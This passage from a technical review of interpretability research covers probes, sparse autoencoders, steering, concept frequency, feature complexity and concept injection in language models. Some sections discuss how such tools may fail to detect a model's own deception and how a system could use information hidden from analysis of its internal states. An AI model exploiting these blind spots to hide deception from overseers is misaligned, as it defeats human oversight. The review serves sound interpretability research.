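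| Texts and concepts | Last token | Mean of all scores | Probe on the averaged activation | Highest-scoring token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software reviews: topics such as speed or installation | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| School essays: counterclaims and rebuttals | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Reddit comments: emotions | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The highest-scoring token works best because most tokens in a passage about joy score no higher than tokens in unrelated text, while a few score far higher. Suppose 3 of the 100 tokens in such a passage score 5 and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.15, which is lower than in an unrelated text where every token scores 0.2. The maximum separates the two texts easily, since it is 5 in the first and 0.2 in the second. For most concepts, detection was best when the threshold let through only the highest-scoring 5 to 10% of the tokens that people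 had labelled as belonging to the concept.

Goldberg and colleagues trace this pattern to attention. Some attention heads (units that each compute their own set of attention weights) both look for a concept and write more of it into the residual stream. A token that already carries the concept strongly then attends more to other such tokens, and its score pulls away from the rest. In a simplified model of such a head, the gap between two tokens' scores grows at each layer by a factor of

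$$1 + \lambda\gamma V$$

where $\gamma$ is how strongly the head looks for the concept, $\lambda$ is how strongly it writes it, and $V$ is the variance of the scores it attends to. As a check, the researchers switched off the heads that fit this description. In 80 of 83 combinations of model and concept, the gap between the highest and the typical scores shrank more than when they switched off heads at random.

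Their data somewhat favour the highest-scoring token, because they chose datasets in which a concept occupies part of a text or an image. For the emotions, they had GPT-4o surround each Reddit comment with neutral filler. The mean might work better for a concept spread thinly over a whole document. SAE latents were also an exception, since changing how many of the high-scoring tokens counted made little difference.

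Even with the right tokens, the method for fitting a detector can make the same concept look easy or hard to detect. Beaglehole and colleagues trained hallucination detectors on question-and-answer data. On similar data, single-layer logistic probes and RFMs performed almost equally well, with F1 scores of 0.927 and 0.917. When they reused the directions to detect hallucinations in general, the logistic probe's score fell to 0.244 and the RFM's to 0.669. Combining all the layers raised these scores to 0.638 and 0.720.

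### What better tuning leaves

In Llama 3.1 8B, extraction accounts for most of the difference between the benchmark's five classes. The gap between the best and worst class fell from 89 points with the closing marker to 5 points after the changes to tokens and labels. The gaps remained wider in larger models. In Llama 3.1 70B, soft labels at first lowered the average from 83.0% to 72.5%. Tripling the number of prompts raised it to 84.3%, but fears still scored only 66.9%, compared with 92.4% for moods. With the same amount of data, Llama 3.3 70B did best on places (94.8%) and worst on experts (77.5%), so the order of the classes also depends on the model.

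Robertson and colleagues' search brought steering close to prompting in Gemma 3 27B. For 18 of the 20 concepts, the best steered score either exceeded the average score of five prompts or fell less than 2 points below it. This comparison somewhat favours steering, because the reported scores come from the same questions used to choose the search's settings. The two exceptions were evil and the Golden Gate Bridge, which also scored poorly in the other models. In Llama 3.3 70B, evil peaked at 59.9 and the bridge at 66.1, while hedging reached 90.3 and a professional tone 93.5.

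These differences are larger than they look, because a perfectly coherent answer without the concept already scores 50. A score of about 60 could mean 90 for coherence and only 30 for evil. The professional tone probably started with a higher score, since chat models are fairly formal without steering. The result for hedging is harder to explain this way, and hedging is much less concrete than a bridge. Robertson and colleagues link the low peaks partly to concepts whose direction changes with the context. Choosing a better layer, strength or averaging method helped little for these concepts.

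## How often a concept appears in the training data

The training data may contain too few examples of a rare concept for the model to learn a usable direction for it, and without one, better tuning can't help. Rarity can also matter when a researcher trains an SAE on the model's activations, because an SAE has a limited number of latents and most of them end up representing common concepts. If the SAE misses a direction the model has learned, a probe or a better SAE can still find it, but no extraction method can find a direction the model lacks.

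### Facts that a model represents linearly

The clearest evidence about the model itself comes from factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 relations with about 10,000 subjects and objects. They used OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, whose training data are public, so they could count how often "France" and "Paris" appear together. For each relation they looked for one linear map from subject to object:

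$$o \approx W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the activation at the subject ("Miles Davis") in a middle layer, and $o$ is the last-layer activation from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). $W$ is the model's Jacobian, averaged over eight example subjects, which measures how much each number in $o$ changes when a number in $s$ changes slightly. The vector $b$ is a constant term. If the same $W$ and $b$ work for nearly every musician, then the model's computation from $s$ to $o$ is close to a single linear step.

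Merullo and colleagues tested each map with an edit that resembles steering. For example, to change the model's answer for Miles Davis from "trumpet" to "guitar", they used an approximate inverse of $W$ to calculate the change needed in $s$, applied it and checked whether the model answered "guitar". The share of edits that succeed is the relation's causality score.

The causality score correlated at 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared in the same stretch of training text. It correlated less strongly with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). The average score exceeded 0.9 once a relation's pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B's training data, 2,000 times in GPT-J's and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B's. When in training a relation reached this threshold mattered little. After only 41 billion of its 2 trillion training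 tokens, OLMo-7B was already very likely to have a good map for any relation whose pairs had passed the threshold.

A model can know a set of rare facts without storing them in a form that one linear map captures. Stars and their constellations co-occurred about 21 times on average, and OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given five examples, but the relation's causality score was only 44%. This suggests that frequency matters for more than whether the model knows the facts, although models do know common facts better and a map cannot recover what the model never learned. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes linearity, because testing this would require training another model on altered data, which costs too much.

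A newer paper, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link with co-occurrence across 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B. It measured how often the linear map gives the same next token as the model, which was 87.5% of the time for capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers. This agreement rate had a rank correlation of only 0.46 with co-occurrence. A better predictor, at 0.74, was how highly the model's activation for the subject already ranks the answer in a neutral prompt, "[subject] is known for". A country's capital tends to rank higher in that prompt than a person's father does.

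Frequent co-occurrence may well create such associations, so this result doesn't rule out frequency as a cause. The two papers also use different scores. Merullo and colleagues preferred the causality score because a map can match the model's next token very often just by repeating a common answer. In six other models, the correlation between the map's accuracy and the neutral-prompt measure ranged from 0.43 to 0.69, so much of the variation remains unexplained.

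### Why an SAE covers the most frequent concepts

An SAE can miss a concept that the model represents perfectly well. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain this as a problem of allocation. Suppose that concept $i$ is present in a fraction $p_i$ of activations, and that the SAE gives it $n_i$ of its $N$ latents. If concepts do not interfere with one another, the average loss is

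$$\sum_i p_i L(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L(n_i)$ is the loss on an activation that contains the concept.

In the simplest case, a concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength. Without a latent it is missing from the reconstruction, so $L(0) = 1$. One latent rebuilds it perfectly and leaves only the sparsity penalty, $L(1) = \lambda$, and a second latent adds nothing. Giving concept $i$ a latent therefore lowers the loss by

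$$p_i(1 - \lambda)$$

Since $1-\lambda$ is the same for every concept, the loss is lowest when the $N$ latents go to the $N$ most frequent concepts. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and an SAE has a latent for a concept present in 1 of 10,000 activations but none for a concept present in 1 of 1,000. Reassigning the latent to the more frequent concept would add 0.00009 to the loss and remove 0.0009, so training favours the swap.

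This derivation doesn't depend on how abstract a concept is. An SAE would learn sarcasm in preference to a rare mineral if sarcasm were more common. In real models, a concept's strength also matters. Because the reconstruction error is squared, capturing a concept that contributes a vector three times as long reduces the error by about nine times as much. A rare but strong concept can therefore get a latent instead of a common but weak one.

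Real SAEs fall short of this ideal. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, which separates the SAE's failures from the model's. With 3,200 latents, enough for every direction, one type of SAE recovered nearly all the directions when they were equally frequent. When the frequencies varied, every type captured only the most frequent directions. Some of this shortfall comes from how the SAEs are trained. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), changes such as reviving inactive latents during training recovered more of the rare directions with a dictionary of the same size.

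In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a weaker guarantee under more realistic assumptions. The concepts' directions need not be perpendicular, and the SAE need not reach the lowest possible loss. The SAE is guaranteed to recover a concept only if that concept's frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all concepts beyond the $N$ most common. If the $i$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of guaranteed concepts grows like $\sqrt{N}$, so a dictionary 100 times as large guarantees only about 10 times as many. In their simulations, SAEs recovered far more concepts than the theorem guarantees. As the dictionary grows, the SAE should still recover common concepts first, then rarer ones.

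### The test on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues tested how a concept's frequency affects whether their three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet have a latent for it. They took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each name, they ran a short prompt through the model and took the five latents that were most active on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any description referred specifically to the concept. The researchers then compared the results with how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data.

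Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a latent was similar in all four categories, and in each SAE it was slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}}$$

A latent is live if it was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. In the largest SAE, 65% of the 34 million latents were dead, which left about 12 million live ones. An element therefore needed to appear roughly once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance of getting its own latent. The smallest SAE had about a million live latents, so its threshold was about once in a million tokens.

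The derivation above partly explains this rule. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the $n$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/n$. If concept frequencies do too, the rarest concept that fits in a dictionary of $N$ latents has a frequency proportional to $1/N$. This explains how the threshold changes with dictionary size, but not why the constant is close to 1.

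Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest SAE. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, so a lack of knowledge in the model doesn't explain the missing latents. The SAE's reconstruction may still represent a borough that has no latent of its own, because several broader latents can identify it together, much as "large city, not a capital" and "in New York state" pick out New York City.

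### A concept seen once in a billion tokens

By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs an SAE with about a billion live latents. If 65% were dead again, the SAE would need nearly three billion latents in total. Each latent has two weights for every number in the activation, one for reading and one for writing. With activations of 4,000 numbers, even a billion latents would take 8 trillion weights, about 45 times as many as GPT-3 has.

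The concept must also appear often enough in the training data for the SAE to learn it. If that took 1,000 occurrences, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a trillion tokens of data. Templeton and colleagues point out that, if every concept needs the same number of occurrences, the data must grow in proportion to the number of concepts. Going from 12 million live latents to a billion would multiply both the dictionary and the data by about 83. Training compute scales with the product of the two, so it would rise roughly 7,000-fold.

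A probe avoids this problem almost entirely. Even for a very rare concept, a researcher can spend a day or two writing the 144 examples that each *AxBench* probe needed. Rarity in ordinary text then matters only if it kept the model from learning the concept. But the researcher has to know which concept to look for, which isn't necessary with an SAE.

### Continuous features that absorb latents

Some properties vary continuously rather than being either present or absent. If a model represents the time of year as a position on a circle, for example, an SAE can cover the circle with a few broad latents or with many narrow ones, each active on a short arc. Every extra latent improves the reconstruction a little. Michaud and colleagues worried that SAEs would keep adding latents to common features of this kind instead of learning rarer concepts.

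Suppose a circular feature is present in 10% of activations, and one more latent would lower the loss on those activations by 0.0001. The average loss over all activations would then fall by 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001. A latent for a new concept present in one activation in a million would lower the average loss by less than 0.000001, so the extra latent goes to the circular feature.

How far this goes depends on two rates. Let the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on each continuous feature as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is its number of latents. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, extra latents on the same feature soon stop being worthwhile, and the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, that number grows only as

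$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary 100 times as large finds about 25 times as many features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which only the most common feature was continuous. An SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features, because the continuous feature took up nearly all the other latents.

This probably doesn't happen in most real SAEs, though Michaud and colleagues leave the question open. When they trained SAEs on points all at the same distance from the centre, extra latents kept helping, in some cases up to at least 10,000. When the distance varied, as it would if the feature were stronger in some texts than in others, the benefit stopped at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle. If SAEs were covering continuous features very finely, many latents would point in almost the same direction.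 In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, they found few such near-duplicates, and in the pairs they examined closely, one latent was dead.

### Latents for rare concepts change from run to run

Even when an SAE has a latent for a rare concept, another SAE trained on the same activations may not. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained several SAEs with 16,384 latents each on Pythia-160M, changing only the random starting weights. They paired latents from different runs and measured the cosine similarity of each pair.

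| Times active per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The similarities varied widely among the rarest latents, with a standard deviation of 0.28, so some had close matches and others had almost none. Less similar pairs also appeared to differ more in meaning. When a language model compared the written descriptions of paired latents, the most similar pairs scored an average of 8.3 out of 10 and the least similar 1.7.

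Song and colleagues reproduced the pattern with artificial data. They sorted 800 concepts into ten groups of unequal frequency and trained an SAE with 80 latents. The number of latents per group grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.4, so a group twice as common got about 2.6 times as many. The rare groups had far fewer latents than concepts. Chance may then determine which of their concepts an SAE learns, so a researcher who finds no latent for a rare concept in one SAE could still find one in another.

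The training texts also affect which concepts recur across SAEs. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on different collections of text, using two models that turn whole texts into vectors. Between 26% and 59% of the latents in one SAE had a close match in another, and latents for concepts common in both collections were more likely to match.

### Training an SAE on chosen texts

If frequency determines which concepts get a latent, researchers can change the frequencies instead of enlarging the dictionary. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, did this with specialised SAEs. They took a small sample of text from a field, used it to retrieve similar documents from a large corpus, and continued training a general SAE on those documents. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of sample text to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of training text. The resulting SAE had latents associated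 with more of the field's rare words than one trained further on the whole corpus.

They also tried replacing the average loss with a tilted loss,

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{tL_j}\right)$$

where $L_j$ is the loss on example $j$ and $m$ is the number of examples. A large $t$ puts most of the weight on the worst-reconstructed examples, which often contain rare concepts. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the average is 2, but the tilted loss with $t = 10$ is about 2.93. Training with it covered more rare words, but the latents were broader, which made them better suited to detection than to precise control.

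For a practical test, the researchers used a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier relied heavily on gender. Removing gender-related latents raised its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately, such as male nurses, from 24.4% to 76.0% with a general SAE and to 88.5% with a specialised one. When the researchers also retrained the classifier, the two SAEs gave almost equal results, at 89.0% and 89.5%.

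Gender is common in biographies, so this result is better evidence that relevant training text helps than that the method can find rare concepts. The benefit was clearer in a harder version of the test with only an eighth of the latents. The general SAE's accuracy for the worst group fell to 48.6%, while the specialised SAE still reached 78.8%, slightly better than the full-sized general SAE. Relevant training text can therefore make up for a much smaller dictionary. But the method depends on the sample text, so the researcher again has to know roughly what to look for.

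### Counting words is not counting concepts

Templeton and colleagues found the threshold of one over the number of live latents using concrete words, which they chose because each has few other meanings. Even so, a search for the element lead also counts the verb "lead". For many other concepts, the frequency of the name is a poor measure of how often the concept appears. Sarcastic remarks, for example, rarely contain the word "sarcasm". Such concepts may well follow the same rule, but testing this would require labelling the concept itself in a very large body of text.

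Co-occurrence counts have the same weakness. When Merullo and colleagues added eight commonsense relations, the correlation between these counts and causality fell to 0.42. They warn that counting texts that contain both "researching history" and "historian" misses many of the texts from which a model learns what historians do. Shared names can also mislead, as when OLMo 3 7B gave associations for the actor Barry Sobel that Rohweder and colleagues trace to a rabbi, Henry Sobel.

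It also matters whether a researcher counts how often a concept appears in the model's training data or in the SAE's. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text much like Claude's training data, so they could not tell whether a latent was missing because the concept was rare in Claude's data or in the SAEs'. For deception, the two frequencies could differ greatly. Novels, court reports and news stories describe many lies, so a model can learn from them what lying is, and an SAE trained on such text is likely to have latents for it. But those are other people's lies, and the SAE's training data may contain almost no cases in which the model itself deceives a user.

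If a model used the same direction for lies described in its training data and lies it tells itself, a latent learned from the more common descriptions would also represent the model's own lies. Templeton and colleagues caution against assuming this, since knowing about lies is different from telling them. A specialised SAE might help, and Muhamed and colleagues suggest using theirs to detect deception. But to train one on a model's own deception, researchers would first need answers they already knew were deceptive.

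## Why simple features take up more of a model's representation than complex ones

One concept can account for ten times as much of the variation in a network's activations as another, even if the two are equally common and the network has learned both perfectly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed this in small networks trained on artificial data. They use "feature" to mean a property of the input that the network learns to output. They mainly compare features that take little computation to detect with features that take more.

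### One easy and one hard feature

The input is a list of zeros and ones. The easy feature is the value of a single entry. The hard feature depends on four other entries:

$$(W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

The complex feature is 1 if an odd number of the four entries are 1, and 0 otherwise. Changing any one of them flips the answer, so no weighted sum of the entries can give it. The remaining entries are noise. A network with four hidden layers has a separate output for each of the two features, and neither feature helps to predict the other.

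After training, the network got both features right on every test input. Both outputs are computed directly from the last hidden layer, so the two features play the same role there. But the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer's activations, and the hard one only about 5%. These figures come from *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up written mainly for neuroscientists.

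To measure variance explained, the researchers predicted the activations from the feature's value alone, using linear regression. For a yes-or-no feature, the best prediction is the average activation of each group, so the share of variance is

$$R^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,\lVert v \rVert^2}{\text{total variance}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of inputs that have the feature and $v$ is the difference in means. Both features are present in half of the inputs, so a tenfold gap in variance means that the easy feature's $v$ is about 3.2 times as long.

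The network uses both directions. Lampinen and colleagues could flip its answer for either feature on every input by adding or subtracting a multiple of that feature's $v$, and the other answer didn't change except at extreme strengths. Flipping the hard feature took a much smaller push because its two groups of activations lie closer together. A feature that explains little variance can therefore be easy to steer.

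### Learning order and alternative encodings

The network learned the easy feature almost immediately and the hard one much later. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest.

To separate learning order from complexity, the researchers trained some networks on the hard feature first and added the easy one only after the networks had learned the hard one. The hard feature began with more variance, but the easy one quickly overtook it. The final gap was narrower than before, but still large.

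The other cause is that a network can encode a hard feature in several ways. For example, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1, it could first compute "at least one" and "both", or it could compute "only the first" and "only the second". The first scheme gives the same intermediate results for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the second distinguishes them but gives the same results for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Since each scheme discards information that the other keeps, no transformation can turn one into the other. The activations also vary with these intermediate results, so the final answer explains only part of the variance.

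To count every possible encoding, the researchers gave each of the 16 combinations of $W$, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ its own label and measured how much variance the labels explained together. When the network had learned both features at once, the gap remained large. When it had learned the hard feature first, the gap vanished, and in some cases the hard feature scored slightly higher. Learning order and alternative encodings together therefore explain the gap in these networks. But the 16-label measure can overstate the hard feature's share, because it includes anything the network encodes about the four entries, even if the answer doesn't depend on it.

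### Prevalence and position in the output

In another experiment, one easy and one hard feature were each present in half of the inputs, and a second easy and a second hard feature were each present in 10%. The networks learned all four perfectly, but the rarer features explained less variance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that rarer features receive fewer updates in training, so the network learns them later.

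Part of this effect comes from the measure. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a feature present in half of the inputs and 0.09 for one present in a tenth. Even if their difference vectors were equally long, the rarer feature would explain 64% less variance.

The researchers also trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to report eight properties of a string of letters, one after another. Just before the output, simpler properties again explained more variance, as did properties reported earlier. The number of possible answers also affected how much variance a property explained. In transformers trained on English sentences, a noun's identity explained far more variance than whether it was singular or plural.

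The preference for simple features has exceptions. When transformers processed nested brackets, the maximum depth of nesting explained the most variance in the part of the network that reads the input, although the simplest feature explained the most near the output. In one experiment, a ResNet, a common type of image network, represented shape more strongly than colour, even though it learned colour first. In the original task, the hard feature took up slightly more of the representation than the easy one under some training settings.

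### How a method can miss a feature that the model uses

Suppose a layer produces four equally common activations: (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The model answers an easy question from the sign of the first number and a hard question from the sign of the second. The two numbers have variances of 9 and 1, so the first accounts for 90% of the total variance.

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the most variable direction perpendicular to it, and so on. Here the first component is the horizontal axis. If a researcher keeps only that component, the activations become (3, 0), (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (−3, 0). The model still answers the easy question correctly every time. But inputs that differ only in their answer to the hard question now have identical activations, so the model's accuracy on that question falls to 50%.

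SAE training also favors the first feature, because leaving it out adds 9 to the squared error of each activation, while leaving out the second adds only 1.

A researcher who has labels for the hard question can easily find its direction by taking the difference in means between the two groups. That difference is (0, 2), and it separates the groups perfectly.

In one of Lampinen and colleagues' networks, two principal components were enough for perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but at least four were needed to do better than chance on the hard one. When they trained a network on more easy features, the hard feature moved to even later components.

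### Can representations give a complete picture?

In the follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers may concentrate on strong, easily detected signals and overlook weaker ones that also matter. Most individual units that carried information about the hard feature still varied more with the easy one, so a researcher who labelled each unit by its strongest signal could miss the hard feature altogether.

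Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so a system can use information that no simple analysis of its internal states would reveal. The example shows that such a system is possible, not that trained networks work this way. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that similar constraints may push networks towards simpler representations.

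Supervised probes are one way to find features with weak signals. In the network above, some linear probe must be able to recover the hard feature from the last hidden layer, because the network's own output is a linear readout of that layer. This is not guaranteed for earlier layers. The training labels also have to separate the concept from simpler ones. When Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy feature if both were highly predictive. A probe meant for a complex concept can likewise learn a simple feature that correlates with it, and a researcher will notice only by testing cases where the two differ.

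The same bias can help a probe. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for feature A using only texts without feature B. In those texts, "A" and "exactly one of A and B" (their XOR) have identical labels, but when B is present their labels are opposite. *Compressed Computation* (2025) examined a toy network in which a linear probe could read either one, but reading the XOR took much larger weights. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it tends to favour the simple feature, which is the one the researcher wanted.

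Causal tests, such as steering, can show that the network uses a direction, but not that it uses nothing else. Researchers often use methods that favour strong features to choose which directions to test, and a large push along one direction can override another mechanism that normally contributes. The follow-up therefore recommends describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible. Someone who knew that the small network had two outputs would soon notice that the strong direction controlled only one of them.

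### Tests in language models

Researchers can't simply repeat this comparison in a large language model, because they don't have a complete list of the features it computes and don't know how well it has learned each one. But they can test parts of the explanation separately.

Language models seem to learn simple patterns first. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper, cites evidence that models learn early to predict a token from the one before it. It also cautions that the bias may be towards frequent patterns, which are often simple. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared the features of Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. Early features tended to detect particular tokens, and later ones grammatical categories. Many of the low-level features lost influence on the output as training continued, so a feature learned early does not necessarily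 stay important.

Variance is an even worse guide to importance in language models than in the small networks. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component held 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. The cause is a few extremely large values that appear at certain tokens and depend little on the text. An SAE can score very well just by reconstructing this one component. If the component holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

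$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share of the total}}{1 - w_1}$$

When one component makes up 99% of the total ($w_1 = 0.99$), an SAE that leaves 0.2% of the total unexplained misses 20% of everything outside that component. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total but missed 33% of what was outside the component. Removing the component before training the SAEs reduced the remaining error by about a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models tested.

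In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) ran a version of the principal-component test on GPT-2. Keeping only the 8 most variable of 768 directions in several middle layers preserved about 95% of the variance but raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 47 to 3,441. Neither this study nor the one by Delisle and Tan tests complexity directly, since the dominant direction in these models is not a simple concept.

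Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, a study of SAE latents that seem to represent reasoning. They first show that an SAE can miss a complex signal that is as strong overall as a simple one. They consider an activation with a cue, such as the word "wait", along one direction and a varied remainder spread over many others. The sparsity penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from each latent's value and sets values smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero.

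Suppose the cue and the remainder each have a squared length of 1, the remainder is spread over 100 directions, and $\lambda = 0.4$. The cue's latent falls from 1 to 0.8, so the SAE keeps 64% of the cue's squared length. The remainder's typical value in each direction is only 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.2, so by their theorem the SAE keeps at most about 5% of the remainder.

Ma and colleagues then looked for latents that were much more active on reasoning than on other text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few associated tokens into non-reasoning text activated 45 to 90% of these latents, depending on the combination. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated them and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not, so no latent passed all the tests.

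The selection method may have contributed to this result, because it scored each text by a latent's highest activation on any token, which favors latents that respond to single words. Several latents could still represent reasoning together.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses causal tests to locate the steps of a calculation. For example, the model adds 17 and 25, which requires carrying a 1. The researchers replace the supposed carry signal with the one from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If they have found the right signal, the answer changes from 42 to 32. They ran similar tests on multiple-choice questions for the correct answer's position and for the answer itself. The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the predicted output at the best layer.

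| Model | Method | Answer | Answer position | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Supervised directions | 94 | 88 | 35 |
| Gemma 2 | SAE latents | 89 | 70 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 | Supervised directions | 99 | 84 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 | SAE latents | 94 | 67 | 55 |

The carry was the hardest to locate in both models, even for the supervised method. A bias against complex features would explain this, but the models may also add numbers without computing a separate carry, which would leave no such signal to find.

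## Concrete and abstract words: what models encode and can report

A concept can be abstract in the sense of being complex, but also in the sense of having low concreteness. Researchers usually study concreteness with single words, because people have rated so many of them. Brysbaert and colleagues published the standard English concreteness ratings in 2014, covering about 40,000 words and drawing on more than 4,000 people. On the scale from 1 to 5, nouns average 3.5 and adjectives 2.5.

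Language models clearly represent how concrete a word is, but there is only thin and contradictory evidence on whether concrete concepts are easier to find or steer than abstract ones.

### Concreteness in similarity judgements

In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) compared how people and models organise 40 German nouns. They showed 40 participants three nouns at a time and asked which one fitted least well. If someone picks "justice" out of "justice", "table" and "chair", then "table" and "chair" count as similar. The participants' choices across all 9,880 possible triplets gave a similarity score for every pair of nouns. For the models, the researchers used the cosine similarity between the nouns' vectors.

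The correlation between human and model similarities ranged from 0.14 for a German GPT-2 to 0.53 for word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. The researchers then predicted each word's vector from its concreteness rating and subtracted the prediction, which lowered the correlations by 20.6% on average. Removing word frequency, word length or similarity in spelling changed them by less than 8%.

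Most of the agreement between people and models therefore remains without concreteness. Iaia and colleagues also made concreteness important by choosing nouns from a cluster of related words whose ratings varied unusually widely. For GPT-2 and a similar model, BERT, they used the vectors that enter the first layer, so the result provides little evidence about what later layers represent.

### A direction for concreteness

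In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, Ghosh and Jiang (2026) asked four newer models to rate the concreteness of one noun in a sentence from 1 to 5. The models' answers correlated with human ratings at 0.58 to 0.66. A small neural network trained to predict the human ratings from the activation at the prompt's last token reached correlations of 0.82 to 0.92. The activations thus contain more information about concreteness than the models' answers do, although the network had the advantage of training on human ratings.

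To find a direction, Ghosh and Jiang compared about 2,200 sentences whose noun had a rating of at least 4 with about 2,100 whose noun had a rating of at most 2. They computed the difference in means at every layer, then extracted the direction these vectors had most in common. They tested it on 500 pairs of sentences that use the same noun literally and figuratively, such as a broken window and a window into a company's plans. From the middle layers onwards, a sentence's position along this direction separated literal from figurative uses with an AUROC of around 0.90. Noun frequency can't explain this, since both sentences in a pair contain the same noun.

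In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction also detected idioms and metaphors in four existing datasets, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.96. It did worse on metonymy, with AUROCs of 0.60 on one dataset and 0.86 on another. An example of metonymy is "The church joined the movement", where "church" stands for its members. Ghosh and Jiang explain that metonymy keeps a word tied to something concrete, so the word's concreteness shifts less.

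They then steered with the direction while the models rewrote sentences under a neutral instruction. Two people judged 100 rewrites per condition, and the table shows how many changed in the intended way.

| Model | Figurative to literal, unsteered | Figurative to literal, steered | Literal to figurative, unsteered | Literal to figurative, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 71 | 0 | 12 |
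| Qwen3-8B | 45 | 68 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52 | 67 | 0 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 39 | 75 | 0 | 15 |

The judges looked for literal language, which is not always concrete. For example, one of the figurative sentences says that a policy "put a roof on employee salaries". A rewrite saying that the policy limited salaries would be literal, but a salary limit is still abstract. The steering results could therefore come from a direction for literal language that overlaps with concreteness. Ghosh and Jiang acknowledge that their direction may carry correlated factors.

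The table also doesn't show that concrete targets are easier to steer towards, because inventing a metaphor is harder than removing one, and the unsteered models already removed 39 to 52 of the metaphors.

### Injecting a word and asking about it

Other experiments test whether a model can report a concept that researchers have added to its activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls adding the concept "concept injection". To get the steering vector $v_c$ for a word $c$, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about $c$", recorded the activation just before its answer, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words.

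In a new prompt, Lindsey then told the model that a researcher would inject a "thought" about a word in half the trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey added $v_c$ to the activations during this question and the answer. A trial succeeded only if the answer was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the word, and named the right concept. At the best layer and strength, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

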